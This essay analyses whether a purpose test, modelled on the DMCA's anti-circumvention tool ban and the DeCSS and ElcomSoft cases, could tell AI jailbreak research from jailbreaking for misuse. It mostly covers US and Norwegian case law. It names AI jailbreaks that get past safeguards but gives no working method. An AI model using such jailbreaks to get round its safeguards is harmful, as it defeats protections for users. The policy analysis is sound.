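# Can a Purpose Test Separate AI Jailbreak Research from Jailbreaking for Misuse? Lessons from the DMCA and DeCSS

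## What the US ban on circumvention tools requires

An AI jailbreak is an input, program or modification that gets an AI system to produce outputs its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are the training, instructions and filters a developer adds so that the system will refuse requests such as help with a fraud or a weapon. Suppose one person publishes a jailbreak so that other researchers can study why a safeguard failed, and another sells the identical jailbreak to customers who want the harmful outputs. A law that stops the seller but not the researcher has to distinguish them by something other than the jailbreak, and purpose is the natural choice.

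"Jailbreaking" is an older term for removing a phone manufacturer's restrictions so that the owner can install unapproved software. An AI jailbreak instead changes what a model will answer, so the shared term can mislead here.

US law has dealt with a similar problem since the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). The Act added section 1201 to title 17 of the US Code, which bans tools for getting round the digital locks on copyrighted works. The section's best-known cases concerned DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. Its wording differs from the common description of it as a ban on tools whose makers or distributors have a "primary intent" to circumvent. The actual wording is much less useful for telling researchers from sellers than that test would be.

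### One ban on acts and two on tools

Section 1201(a)(1), as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, prohibits circumventing an access control. An access control is a technical measure, such as a password or encryption, that in its ordinary operation requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before a person can access the work. Circumventing it means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the control, without the owner's authority.

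Section 1201(a)(2) is a tool ban. It forbids anyone to "manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide, or otherwise traffic in" a technology, product, service, device, component or part that meets one of three descriptions:

- **The design prong** covers anything "primarily designed or produced for the purpose of circumventing" an access control.
- **The use prong** covers anything with "only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than to circumvent" one.
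- **The marketing prong** covers anything that a person markets for use in circumventing an access control, or that someone acting in concert with that person markets in this way with that person's knowledge.

Section 1201(b)(1) applies the same three prongs to tools that defeat a different sort of measure, one that lets a person access a work but stops them from, for example, copying it. The statute does not ban the act of circumventing these measures. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Report 105-190* (1998) explains that copyright law had long prohibited infringement, so the tool ban in (b) reinforced an existing prohibition. No earlier law had made circumventing an access control unlawful in itself, so Congress had to add that prohibition in (a)(1).

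The statute joins the three prongs with "or", so a product needs to meet only one to be covered. The bill's manager wrote in the House Judiciary Committee's *Section-by-Section Analysis of H.R. 2281* (1998) that trafficking in a product that meets "one or more of the three points" could lead to liability. The Senate committee likewise wrote in a footnote that a device that escapes the design prong is still illegal if it falls under either of the others.

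A law modelled on section 1201 could apply to doors and to a shopkeeper who sells a toolmaker's lock pick. The shopkeeper would break that law if the toolmaker designed the pick mainly for opening doors without their owners' permission, if the pick had hardly any other commercial use, or if the shopkeeper advertised it for that purpose. The Senate Judiciary Committee made a similar comparison, likening the ban to a law against breaking into a house with a tool whose primary purpose is breaking into houses.

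A lock pick made for locksmiths is meant for opening doors with the owner's consent, which is not circumvention. The Senate committee reasoned similarly about programs that recover forgotten passwords. It concluded that these programs did not violate the section because they had a substantial legitimate use and people would run them to get back into their own documents.

The tool bans reach further than the ban on acts in one respect. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt users of particular classes of works from the ban on circumventing access controls, but section 1201(a)(1)(E) prevents anyone from using such an exemption as a defence to the tool bans. A user might therefore be allowed to circumvent an access control even though nobody may legally sell her a tool for doing so.

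### Where intent comes in

The civil tool ban does not contain the words "primary intent." In the design prong, "primarily" modifies "designed or produced." Only the marketing prong mentions knowledge, and it means knowledge of the marketing. A shopkeeper whose business partner advertises a lock pick to burglars falls under this prong if he knows about the advertisement, regardless of what he knows about his customers.

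Congress put an explicit intent requirement in the next section of the same chapter, but not in the tool bans. Section 1202(a) bans the supply of false copyright information only when a person acts "knowingly and with the intent to induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal infringement". According to the House Judiciary Committee's analysis of the tool bans, a plaintiff does not have to prove that a device was "expressly intended to facilitate circumvention".

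Still, the common description has some basis in what was said about the bill. Peters (1997), in *Statement of Marybeth Peters*, her testimony to a House subcommittee as Register of Copyrights, described the bill as aimed at "bad actors" who deliberately facilitate unlawful activity. The Senate committee, discussing a hypothetical device that would clearly break the law, pointed to the manufacturer's "unlawful intent" together with the marketing and the lack of other uses. The best way to reconcile these remarks with the text is to treat intent as evidence of what a tool was designed for. If the toolmaker had written "for burglars" in his notebook, that would be strong evidence of what he designed the pick for, but a pick with no other use would still be banned if he had written nothing.

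Part of the trouble is that "purpose" covers at least five different facts about a tool and the people who handle it, and these need to be kept separate.

| | In the lock-pick example | Role in the civil tool ban |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The pick opens a lock without its key | Evidence of design; the use prong weighs it against the pick's other uses |
| Designer's purpose | The toolmaker made it for opening doors without permission | The subject of the design prong |
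| Distributor's purpose | The shopkeeper wants customers to open such doors | No prong requires it, though his advertising may reveal it |
| Knowledge | The shopkeeper knows that some customers are burglars | Not required; the marketing prong mentions only knowledge of the marketing |
| Motive | He needs the rent, or wants to shame the lock company | No bearing on civil liability; financial gain matters for crimes |

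The difference between the second and third rows matters for a shopkeeper who sells a pick he had no part in making. Under the design prong, he is liable if the toolmaker designed it mainly for opening doors without permission, even if he stocks it for hobbyists and refuses to serve anyone he suspects.

The purpose that matters under the design prong is circumvention, not whatever the person does after gaining access. A toolmaker who builds a pick to open strangers' doors, studies how their locks fail, and steals nothing has still designed a tool for opening doors without permission, just as a burglar's supplier has. Section 1201 has exceptions for some kinds of research, but those are separate provisions with their own conditions, and the prong itself makes no allowance for a toolmaker's research aims.

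If a researcher and a seller release the same jailbreak, an AI rule that copied the design prong word for word would catch both releases or neither, because the jailbreak's author made it to get past a safeguard, no matter who later distributes it. The use prong would also have trouble separating them, because the same text has the same range of uses. The marketing prong comes closest, since it depends on how each distributor presents the jailbreak. But it covers marketing for use *in circumventing*, and a researcher who announces a working jailbreak is telling readers that it gets past the safeguard. Whether that is marketing would depend on how a court read the word. The seller differs from the researcher by offering harmful outputs, and none of the three prongs covers that difference.

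### Civil remedies and crimes

Anyone injured by a violation can sue in federal district court under section 1203. The court can order the defendant to stop, but it cannot impose a prior restraint on speech or press protected by the First Amendment. It can also impound devices and, in a final judgment, order their destruction. The plaintiff can choose either actual damages plus the violator's profits or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer or performance of service. If a court counted every copy as a device, someone who sold a thousand copies of a circumvention program would owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million in statutory damages. The court can triple the award if the defendant commits another violation within three years of a judgment.

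The treatment of innocent violators is good evidence that liability does not depend on intent. If a violator proves that they were "not aware and had no reason to believe" that their acts broke the law, the court may reduce or cancel the damages. If the violator who proves this is a nonprofit library, archive or educational institution, or a public broadcaster, the court must cancel them. Such a provision would have little purpose if liability already required a guilty mind.

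Under section 1204, violating section 1201 is a crime only if a person does it "willfully and for purposes of commercial advantage or private financial gain". A shopkeeper who gives lock picks away because he thinks locks are a fraud on the public can lose a civil suit, but he commits no crime unless he also seeks some financial advantage. This is the only provision that makes the penalties for trafficking in tools depend on a person's state of mind and reasons, which prosecutors have had to prove in criminal trials under the Act. A first offence carries a fine of up to $500,000, up to five years in prison, or both, and the maximums double for later offences. Section 1204 exempts the same nonprofit institutions and public broadcasters altogether.

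The financial-gain requirement would help separate the two people with the jailbreak, since one of them is selling it. But it is a rough guide, because researchers draw salaries and sometimes collect rewards for the flaws they find, and a person who wants to cause harm may ask for no money.

### Why Congress wrote "primarily designed"

Congress already had a test for devices with both good and bad uses. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), a case about home video recorders, the Supreme Court held that the maker of a copying device is not liable for its customers' infringement as long as the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Under a test like that, a shopkeeper who sells a lock pick would not be liable if customers could also use it to open their own front doors.

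Peters explained that the *Sony* test would not meet the United States' obligations under two 1996 treaties, which required "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against circumvention. Nearly any circumvention device could pass the test, even one that people used only for infringement, because somebody could in principle use it on a work whose copyright had expired or for a fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent. The test would therefore give copyright owners almost no protection.

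Some people urged Congress to punish only the act of circumvention and leave devices alone, arguing that devices are neutral. Peters answered that individuals who circumvent are hard to find and hard to get meaningful relief from, and that commercial suppliers make large-scale circumvention possible. This practical argument depends on there being suppliers whom a court can reach.

A 1995 bill would have banned devices according to their "primary purpose or effect". The Copyright Office objected that a device's primary purpose could be difficult to prove, and that the word "effect" put honest makers at risk, since customers might use a device intended for legitimate purposes mainly to circumvent. The 1998 wording replaced "effect" with the three prongs. Peters thought this would protect the maker of a legitimate product that customers unexpectedly used to circumvent, provided that a commercially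 significant number of them also used it as intended.

It is less clear that the new wording dealt with the problem of proof, because a court must still decide what a tool was "primarily designed" to do. The drafters did allow a plaintiff who cannot prove the design to try to prove the uses or the marketing instead. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 105-551*, the Judiciary Committee admitted that it was "not easy to draw the line" between proper and improper uses of decoding equipment, and called the three prongs a reasonable compromise. Video recorders and personal computers would be safe under all three. But a manufacturer could not escape the ban by designing a device mainly for circumvention and labelling it as a common household appliance.

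Members of Congress disagreed about how much of *Sony* survived. Peters had described the use prong as a tightened version of the *Sony* test, which looks at how much people actually use a product for legitimate purposes instead of whether they could. According to the House Judiciary Committee analysis a year later, the *Sony* test still governed claims of contributory infringement but "is not part of this legislation". Others stressed how little the ban covered. Bliley (1998), in *Remarks of Rep. Bliley on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, referred to the "very limited scope of the device provisions", and Tauzin (1998), in *Remarks of Rep. Tauzin on H.R. 2281*, described their target as "black boxes", as opposed to staple goods such as video recorders. These remarks differ in tone, but everyone seems to have agreed on the easy cases.

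Peters had named those easy cases in 1997. She said that nobody should be able to profit from activities intentionally aimed at circumvention, and that the law should not stop the sale of multi-purpose products with substantial lawful uses. The difficulty, she said, was the grey area between them. DeCSS fit neither description, because its only function was to defeat an access control and its distributors gave it away for free.

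## How the courts judged the purpose of those who distributed DeCSS

Film studios began selling DVDs in early 1997, once they had the Content Scramble System (CSS), an encryption scheme to protect the films from copying. To show a CSS-protected film, a player needs both the decryption method and a secret key. In the main DeCSS case, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, the federal trial judge explained that manufacturers could license both for a modest fee (Kaplan, 2000). The licence required them to keep the keys secret and build players that could show a film but not copy it.

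Those terms were a problem for Linux, an operating system whose developers publish their source code so that anyone can inspect and improve it. Nobody can publish a player's whole code and also keep its key secret. Linux had no DVD player in the autumn of 1999, although two companies had licences to make one by the time of the trial in 2000.

Jon Johansen, a Norwegian then aged fifteen, was one of several people discussing the problem in online chat rooms. Three Norwegian appeal judges later reconstructed how he wrote DeCSS (Skjæggestad, Stavang and Austbø, 2003, *The Norwegian DVD case*). Someone calling himself "the nomad" had worked out the decryption method by taking apart a commercial player program that left its keys more or less unprotected. Derek Fawcus, a programmer active on a Linux video mailing list, had written code for another part of the system. Johansen combined the two and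 added a user interface so that people who knew nothing about programming could use the result. After trying DeCSS on part of *The Matrix*, he put the program on the internet on 6 October 1999.

DeCSS was a Windows program that decrypted a film and saved an unprotected copy on the user's hard disk. The user could then play that copy on an unlicensed machine or duplicate it like any other file. A person who wanted to watch a film on Linux would start with the same step as a person who wanted to pirate it.

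### The posting, the injunction and the links

In November 1999 Eric Corley, the publisher of the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, wrote an article for its website about the breaking of CSS and the film industry's attempts to shut down sites that carried DeCSS. The article mentioned that people could use the program to copy DVDs. At the end Corley posted DeCSS itself and links to other sites where readers could find it. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit quoted his testimony that in journalism you have to "show your evidence", and that leaving out the code would have been "analogous to printing a story about a picture and not printing the picture".

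Hundreds of other sites were posting DeCSS. The industry sent them letters demanding that they stop, and some did. In January 2000 eight studios sued Corley and two other men, Shawn Reimerdes and Roman Kazan, under the DMCA, and later added Corley's company as a defendant. Reimerdes and Kazan settled before the trial ruling, though it still bears Reimerdes's name.

On 20 January Kaplan issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, that barred the defendants from posting DeCSS. The studios also asked him to ban links to it, but he declined to consider this because they had not raised it in their written motion. Corley took the program down but kept adding links to "mirror" sites that carried copies, and by July there were nearly five hundred. He called this "electronic civil disobedience". His site displayed a banner reading "Stop the MPAA" (the studios' trade association)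 and, under it, an appeal to readers all over the world to "take a stand and mirror these files".

The studios now wanted a permanent ban on both the posting and the linking, and Kaplan granted it in August 2000 after a trial without a jury. He found Corley liable for both, but Corley's purpose mattered much more in the ruling on links.

### Why the Linux argument failed

Kaplan began with the design prong. CSS counted as an access control because a player needed keys to show a film, and those keys could be lawfully obtained only under a licence. The defendants had argued that CSS was too weak to "effectively" control access. Kaplan answered that if the law covered only unbreakable access controls, it would not protect the ones that needed protection.

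Judge Kaplan found it "perfectly obvious" that DeCSS was designed primarily to circumvent CSS. Johansen and Corley had both admitted in testimony that the program's sole purpose was to decrypt CSS, and, he wrote, "that is all it does". Because the program had no other use, it also met the use prong.

The defendants' main reply was that Johansen and his collaborators had written DeCSS to help build a Linux player, not to pirate films. Kaplan held that this was "immaterial" to whether the defendants had broken the tool ban. The design prong concerns only circumvention, and a Linux user who decrypts a film circumvents CSS just as a pirate does. Kaplan added that whether the defendants themselves wanted anyone to infringe copyright "simply does not matter".

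The defence also argued that anyone who buys a DVD has the copyright owner's authority to watch it, so decrypting it for that purpose could not be circumvention. Kaplan called this "pure sophistry", because the statute requires the copyright owner's consent to the decryption itself. The Second Circuit later agreed that authority to view a disc is not authority to decrypt it. If the argument had succeeded, a customer's lawful aim would have counted in the program's favour. Norwegian judges, applying a different statute, sided with the buyer on a very similar point.

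Kaplan did find one mental requirement in the tool ban, because he reasoned that a person cannot "traffic" in something without being aware of what it is. He read the ban as covering anyone who makes a circumvention tool available "knowing its nature, for the purpose of allowing others to acquire it". A shopkeeper who sold a box of old tools without knowing it contained a lock pick would presumably not meet this requirement, but almost anybody who deliberately posts a program will. Corley's journalistic reasons did not help him, because he wanted his readers to have the code, whatever he hoped they would do with it.

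### What Kaplan made of Johansen's motives

Kaplan allowed that motive might matter, but only under the statutory exceptions. One exception lets a person who has reverse-engineered a program share what he learned "solely" so that other programs can work with it. The defendants argued that this covered DeCSS because Linux computers needed it to play DVDs.

The reverse-engineering defense failed on several grounds unrelated to Johansen's state of mind. Corley had copied DeCSS from someone else's site and had not reverse-engineered anything himself. The exception also did not allow anyone to publish a circumvention tool to the general public.

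But Kaplan also addressed Johansen's motives. Johansen had testified that he wanted a Linux player, and that he wrote a Windows program only because Linux could not yet read the file system used on DVDs. Kaplan wrote that even if this were true, Johansen knew that Windows users could run the program and that anybody could copy the decrypted files. He described Johansen as a very talented young man who saw cracking CSS as an end in itself and a way to show his ability. He found that the developers had not written DeCSS solely to make a Linux player, "if, indeed, developing a Linux-based DVD player was among their purposes".

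Kaplan was deciding whether Linux was the *only* purpose, because the exception required that. He did not find that Johansen wrote DeCSS to help pirates. He held that the exceptions for encryption research and security testing did not apply because the defendants were doing neither.

### Liability without a proven pirate

The studios conceded at trial that they had no direct evidence of any specific instance of someone decrypting a film with DeCSS and then sending it over the internet. Kaplan complained that the defendants repeated this "as if it were a mantra".

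Kaplan thought the indirect evidence was good enough. The studios' expert had easily found a stranger in a chat room willing to swap a decrypted copy of *The Matrix* for a copy of *Sleepless in Seattle*. The exchange took about six hours. An investigator for the studios' trade association had downloaded between five and ten films that came from DVDs. One website listed 650 decrypted films, though Kaplan did not accept the list as proof that they were available. He noted that advertisements for such films first appeared in large numbers in late 1999, just after the release of DeCSS.

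This is fairly strong evidence that people were trading films copied from DVDs, but weaker evidence that they were using DeCSS. Other decryption programs existed, and Kaplan cited nothing to show which one the stranger had used on *The Matrix*. He tied the copying to DeCSS partly on the facts that it worked on a wider range of discs than its rivals and that a website promoting a popular program for compressing films recommended it. He also relied on an old rule that if several people commit substantially the same wrong, and each is equally likely to have caused the injury, each must prove that he did not. Rival programs would have been just as illegal as DeCSS, so Corley could not avoid liability by blaming them.

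The studios could get an injunction without proving that anyone had pirated a film with DeCSS, or that Corley had wanted anyone to. They had to show only a threat of injury, and Kaplan thought the mere availability of DeCSS had already injured them. He compared it to a national newspaper printing the combination to a bank vault, which forces the bank to change the lock even if nobody uses the combination.

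### The linking test

The links were a harder problem, because after January 2000 Corley no longer distributed the program himself. Some of his links led to pages that started a download immediately, and others to pages that offered only DeCSS. Kaplan treated both as equivalent to posting the program. He was more cautious about the links to sites with plenty of other material. He wrote that a person who linked to a newspaper's website would not be trafficking in DeCSS merely because the program happened to be somewhere on the site. But Corley had also urged other sites to post the program, checked that they appeared to have done so, and told his readers they could get it by clicking.

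So the statute covered Corley's links. Kaplan then considered whether the First Amendment allowed this, and he was concerned that website owners who feared a lawsuit would stop linking to things. He borrowed his solution from libel law, under which a public official who sues must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. A court may not ban a link to a site carrying circumvention technology, or impose liability for one, unless there is clear and convincing evidence of three things about the people responsible for it:

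- **Knowledge of the material.** They know, at the time that matters, that the technology is on the site they link to.
- **Knowledge that it is unlawful.** They know that it is circumvention technology which nobody may lawfully offer.
- **Purpose of disseminating it.** They create the link, or keep it up, in order to spread that technology.

The "clear and convincing" standard is stricter than the one in most civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but less strict than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

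The third element concerns whether the person linking meant to spread the tool, regardless of what they hoped people would do with it. Kaplan explained in a footnote that courts would look at all the circumstances to determine this purpose. If a site advertised its links as a way to get DeCSS, a court would presumably conclude that it had made them for that reason. A link straight to a page containing only DeCSS would be more suspicious than a link to the home page of a large site that had DeCSS somewhere inside. Anyone can observe how a site describes its links and where they lead, so a plaintiff would not need an admission or private writings to prove purpose.

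Corley's purpose was easy to prove. He knew what DeCSS was and what the linked sites contained. His site had at first promoted DeCSS as a way to get free movies, and it later kept the links up in what Kaplan called "an effort to defeat effective judicial relief". The studios would have had much less evidence against someone who had posted the same links without comment.

Knowledge of unlawfulness is a little harder to show. Kaplan wrote that the defendants "now know" that spreading DeCSS violates the Act, but he had just told them so in the same ruling. That is enough for an injunction, which governs future conduct and was what the studios wanted. A person sued for damages over a link made before any court had ruled on the program might have a better defense.

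In the final judgment, Kaplan barred the defendants from posting DeCSS and did not make that ban depend on their purpose. He barred them from linking only where they did it knowingly and "for the purpose of disseminating DeCSS".

### What the Second Circuit decided and left open

Corley appealed, mainly on constitutional grounds, and the Second Circuit upheld the injunction in November 2001. He decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court, so the ruling stood.

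After hearing argument, the appeal judges asked both sides about the linking test. Corley's lawyers said it was too weak because it did not require proof that the linker intended to cause harm or to help someone else cause it. They also said a court should be able to ban a link only where it could ban a printed publication from giving the address of a place that supplied prohibited material. The studios and the government were willing to defend the injunction under Kaplan's test, though the government had reservations about requiring clear and convincing evidence.

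The court rejected both of Corley's proposals because of how quickly links can spread a program. If a newspaper prints the address of a bookshop that sells obscene books, a court can act against the shop before many people have bought one. But anyone in the world can use a link to get the program at once, before a court can act.

The Second Circuit then declined to decide whether the First Amendment required "a test as rigorous as Judge Kaplan's". The evidence had met that strict test, so the injunction would also have survived a looser one. The linking test therefore remains a trial judge's rule that the appeal court neither adopted nor rejected. A later court could accept less proof of purpose without contradicting the Second Circuit. A court bound by that decision would find it harder to hold that the Constitution requires an intent to harm, although a legislature could still write such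 a requirement into a new law.

The appeal judges also seem to have viewed Johansen more kindly than Kaplan did. In their account of the facts, they wrote that the record "suggests" he was trying to develop a Linux player. They upheld the injunction anyway, which clearly shows that his motive did not decide the case.

In a footnote, the judges assumed in Corley's favour that the studios had authorised buyers to decrypt discs for use on other systems, and that DeCSS was primarily designed for that use. Even then, they wrote, he would escape only the design prong. He could still be liable under the marketing prong, because the defendants had "marketed" DeCSS for copying DVDs. They cited the same page of Corley's testimony that Kaplan had cited for the promise of free movies. Although the footnote was not necessary to the decision, the judges evidently thought that a person could market something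 without selling it, since Corley had given the program away.

### Johansen's acquittals in Norway

Norwegian prosecutors had meanwhile charged Johansen himself under section 145 of the penal code. In *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case*, Rieber-Mohn (2004) summarised the section as making it a crime to gain unlawful access to data by breaking a security measure or doing something similar. Because the section concerns access to data, supplying a tool matters only if the supplier has contributed to somebody else's unlawful access.

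The Oslo first instance court acquitted Jon Johansen in January 2003 (*Jon Johansen Court Decision*, 2003). On his own use of DeCSS, it held that a person who buys a lawfully made DVD is entitled to watch it, even in a way the producer did not expect and even by breaking a protection. The prosecution had not proved that Johansen used the program on any pirated disc. Kaplan had dismissed a similar argument as sophistry. It succeeded in Oslo because liability under section 145 depended on whether Johansen was entitled to the data, whereas under the DMCA it depends on whether the copyright owner agreed to the decryption.

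The Oslo court still had to decide whether Johansen was liable for other people's use of DeCSS. The prosecution had no example of anyone using it on an illegally acquired disc, so he could at most be guilty of attempting to contribute to a crime. The judges started from the principle that a person who supplies goods with a lawful use is not normally an accomplice when a customer misuses them. But in 1996 Norway's Supreme Court had upheld liability for a seller of otherwise legal goods whose way of doing business clearly showed that he meant them only for making illegal alcohol. The Oslo court therefore had to ask whether Johansen meant to help people pirate films, which Kaplan had not needed to decide.

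The evidence was mixed. "The nomad" emailed the decryption code to Fawcus, saying that he hoped it would contribute to a Linux player. But Johansen had written online that the FreeBSD operating system was much better than Linux, and in late October 1999 he still did not have Linux on his computers. He wanted DeCSS to be easy for "the average joe" to use, and the court could not see that any of his later improvements had helped anyone build a Linux player. In one chat he joked that "we'll be copying dvds in notime" once the price of DVD burners fell. In another he told someone to stay out of his chat channel because "we are criminals in there".

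The judges were reluctant to put much weight on chat-room talk of either kind. They found it hard to reach any certain conclusion about his purpose, and held that the prosecution had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that he intended to contribute to piracy.

The prosecution appealed and lost again in December 2003. The appeal judges, Skjæggestad and colleagues, were less hesitant than the trial court and accepted that Johansen had aimed to contribute to a Linux player. They believed his explanation for writing a Windows program, and a witness told them that his work had made it easier for others to test their own parts of a player. They also pointed out that piracy would have been a strange goal in 1999, when sending an uncompressed film over a typical fast home connection would have taken about twelve days and a DVD burner cost roughly 20,000 kroner ($2,500). They wrote that Johansen must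 have realised people might misuse the program, but that this did not make him liable.

Kaplan had heard evidence that a film could be sent over the internet in anything from three minutes to six hours. This contradicts the Norwegian findings less than it seems to, because his figures assumed compression and included very fast university networks. He was also assessing the threat that the studios faced in 2000 and afterwards, whereas the Norwegian judges wanted to know what a teenager could plausibly have been trying to do in the autumn of 1999.

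The studios were dismayed, according to *Oslo Court OKs Personal Copying of DVDs*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times. The acquittals may be a limited guide to later Norwegian law, however. After the first verdict, a note in IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, pointed out that Norway had changed its legislation since Johansen's acts and that the result might have been different under the new rules.

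### The California trade-secret case

The third dispute was about whether posting DeCSS revealed a trade secret. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS to manufacturers, sued Andrew Bunner and others who had posted the program online. The state of mind at issue was knowledge of where the information came from. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California described a website operator who posted another's secrets when he knew, or had reason to know, that someone had acquired them by improper means.

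The case spent four years in the California courts. The trial court issued a preliminary injunction, and a court of appeal reversed it on free speech grounds. The state Supreme Court then held that the injunction was constitutional if the trial court had been right about the trade secret, an assumption it did not test. Stanford CIS (2003), a law school centre that summarised the decision, noted that the judges called it "quite limited". The Supreme Court sent the case back to the California Court of Appeal (2004) to decide whether the evidence supported the injunction.

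*California Appellate Court Rules DeCSS Ban Unlawful* reported that the information in DeCSS had probably stopped being secret by the time the DVD Copy Control Association asked for an injunction, because so many sites had republished the program.

Corley had made a similar argument in New York, that an injunction was pointless when DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan was troubled by the argument but rejected it because it would reward defendants for getting as many other people as possible to break the law with them. He wrote that someone about to burn a pasture is not excused because a wildfire is already heading towards it. The different outcomes make sense given what each law protects. Trade secret law does not protect information that everybody has, but the DMCA still protects an access control after everybody has the means to defeat it. Bunner won because DeCSS had spread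 so widely, and what he wanted people to do with it did not decide the case.

### Which purposes counted

Only the Norwegian rulings gave any weight to whether someone wanted the program used for piracy. Under the DMCA, Corley would have been liable for posting DeCSS even if he had hoped that nobody would copy a film with it. His liability for the links did depend on his purpose, but only on whether he meant to spread the program.

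This limits how well the linking test could distinguish a researcher from a seller. The test protects a person who links to a news site that happens to host a forbidden tool. But a researcher who links to a working tool so that colleagues can download and study it intends to spread it, as does a seller who links to it for customers. To distinguish them, a court would have to ask something closer to the question the Oslo judges asked about Johansen. Those judges had his chat logs, emails and testimony, and still could not say with any certainty what he had wanted.

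## When purpose or intent is hard to prove

The Norwegian prosecutors lost because they could not prove what Johansen had wanted. American copyright owners and prosecutors might have the same trouble, since the DMCA's tool ban also refers to purpose and a defendant can always claim an innocent one. Some evidence supports the claim that violations are hard to prove, and most of it comes from a criminal case that the US government lost.

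### The ElcomSoft prosecution

ElcomSoft, a Moscow software company, sold the Advanced eBook Processor, a program for digital books in a format made by Adobe Systems. In *United States v. Elcom Ltd*, the trial judge, Whyte (2002), explained that Adobe's system let a publisher decide whether a buyer could copy a book, print it, lend it or have it read aloud by the computer. Buyers could usually open a book only on the computer that had downloaded it. ElcomSoft's program removed these restrictions and left a "naked PDF". A buyer could then back up the book or move it to a second computer, but could just as easily email it to strangers.

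In July 2001 an ElcomSoft programmer, Dmitry Sklyarov, gave a talk about the program at the Defcon hackers' conference in Las Vegas, and the authorities arrested him. *ElcomSoft verdict* (Bowman, 2002) reported that Adobe had worked with the prosecutors but backed away from the case against Sklyarov after programmers protested. The prosecutors set aside the charges against him in return for his testimony and instead pursued the company on four charges over designing and marketing the software and one of conspiracy.

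ElcomSoft first asked Whyte to dismiss the indictment. It pointed out that Congress had not banned the act of circumventing a restriction on copying, because Congress wanted to leave room for fair use. The company argued that Congress must therefore have meant to ban only tools intended for infringement, and that the statute was too vague to enforce because it gave manufacturers no way to tell which tools those were. The government answered that the ban covered every tool primarily designed to circumvent, including tools designed for fair use. Whyte sided with the government in May 2002 and let the case go to trial.

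Whyte's ruling made the prosecutors' job much easier because they did not need evidence that ElcomSoft built its program for pirates, as the company's reading of the statute would have required. They had to show only that ElcomSoft built the program to remove Adobe's restrictions, which the company did not deny.

But this was a criminal case, so the prosecutors also had to prove that ElcomSoft acted willfully and for financial gain. Gain was easier to prove because the company was selling the program. According to *ElcomSoft Jury to Hear Final Arguments*, the prosecutor opened the trial by calling the program a "burglar tool" that the company had sold for money. Prosecutors would have had more difficulty proving gain against someone like Corley, who gave DeCSS away.

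### The argument over "willfully"

A person who breaks the law can usually be convicted even if he did not know the law existed. Congress occasionally departs from this rule by punishing only "willful" violations, according to a legal analysis circulated on the mailing list Politech (2002). The meaning of "willful" is somewhat disputed, and the two sides in the ElcomSoft case proposed different definitions for the jury.

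The government wanted jurors to treat an act as willful if the company did it "voluntarily and intentionally", and not through ignorance, mistake or accident. In their *Trial Brief* (2002), ElcomSoft's lawyers, Burton, Sutro and Iskander, objected that this would require only a deliberate act, which selling a program always is. They said the government should have to prove that ElcomSoft knew its conduct was unlawful and meant to disobey the law. They relied on Supreme Court decisions about tax and banking crimes, where the rules are complicated enough that someone might break them in good faith. They also argued that an honest mistake about the law should be a defence even if it was unreasonable.

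Whyte's instruction was close to what the defence had asked for. Bowman reported that Whyte told jurors they could convict only if they agreed that the company's representatives knew their actions were illegal and intended to violate the law. Both sides accepted that ElcomSoft had sold software designed to crack copy protection, so the trial was mostly about the company's state of mind.

The evidence on that question was fairly good for ElcomSoft. Sklyarov and the company's president testified that they had not thought the program was illegal and had not intended customers to use it on books they had not bought. An Adobe engineer conceded that two firms Adobe hired to search the web for unauthorised eBooks had found none. Out-Law News' *Jury acquits Russian developers in landmark copyright case* reported that ElcomSoft sold only 25 copies and withdrew the program within five days of learning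 that it might violate US law.

Sklyarov also described a mix of purposes that many security researchers would recognise. He said in his deposition that he wrote about 80 percent of the program as part of his graduate dissertation, and that ElcomSoft developed it partly for profit and partly "to show the weaknesses". Neither purpose would have been a defence under the design prong. Under Whyte's instruction, they could help only by making it more believable that the company thought it was acting lawfully.

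In December 2002 the jury acquitted ElcomSoft. According to Out-Law News, the jurors thought that the product violated the DMCA but that the company had not knowingly broken the law. The foreman, Dennis Strader, said the jurors had found the statute confusing, which helped convince them that executives from Russia might not fully understand it.

Strader also said that the defence's fair use argument had made a big impact, according to a news report that Reinhold passed on in *ElcomSoft verdict*, a message to a mailing list about DVD law. Jurors had asked Whyte to clarify "fair use" soon after they began deliberating. Strader said that the eBook formats left buyers with "no rights at all", an idea the jurors had found hard to accept. Reinhold concluded that the jury had gone beyond the question of willfulness. CITP Blog's *ElcomSoft Acquitted* (2002) took the narrower view that the verdict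 rested on what ElcomSoft knew about the DMCA when it sold the product. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, since a juror who thinks people ought to be able to back up their own books will more readily believe that a company thought so too.

Either way, the prosecutors lost because they could not prove that a foreign company knew about a new and confusing American law, not because they could not prove what the program was for. Ignorance of the law becomes a less plausible defence as the law becomes better known. A company that had kept selling the program for a year after a warning from Adobe would have been much easier to convict. Reason's *A Loss for the Digital Millenium Copyright Act* quoted Bowman's report that outside lawyers thought the verdict was a bad sign for future prosecutions, but a jury's verdict does not bind later courts.

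### Products that do several things

The other argument for the claim concerns the word "primarily". DeCSS and the Advanced eBook Processor each did essentially one thing, so nobody had to decide which function was primary. But suppose the toolmaker from the earlier example sells a pocket knife with a corkscrew, scissors and one blade shaped for picking locks. He can say he designed it primarily for camping. If a court had to weigh the lock-picking blade against the knife's other tools, a manufacturer could avoid the design prong by adding more of those other tools.

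321 Studios made an argument like this about its two DVD-copying products. DVD Copy Plus bundled other people's software with a guide to making backups, and DVD-X Copy decrypted a film, copied it and then deleted the decrypted data from the computer. In April 2002, the company sued the film studios, asking a federal court in California to declare both products lawful. It said it had designed them to let people copy all or part of a DVD, and that unlocking CSS, the encryption on DVDs, was just one of their features.

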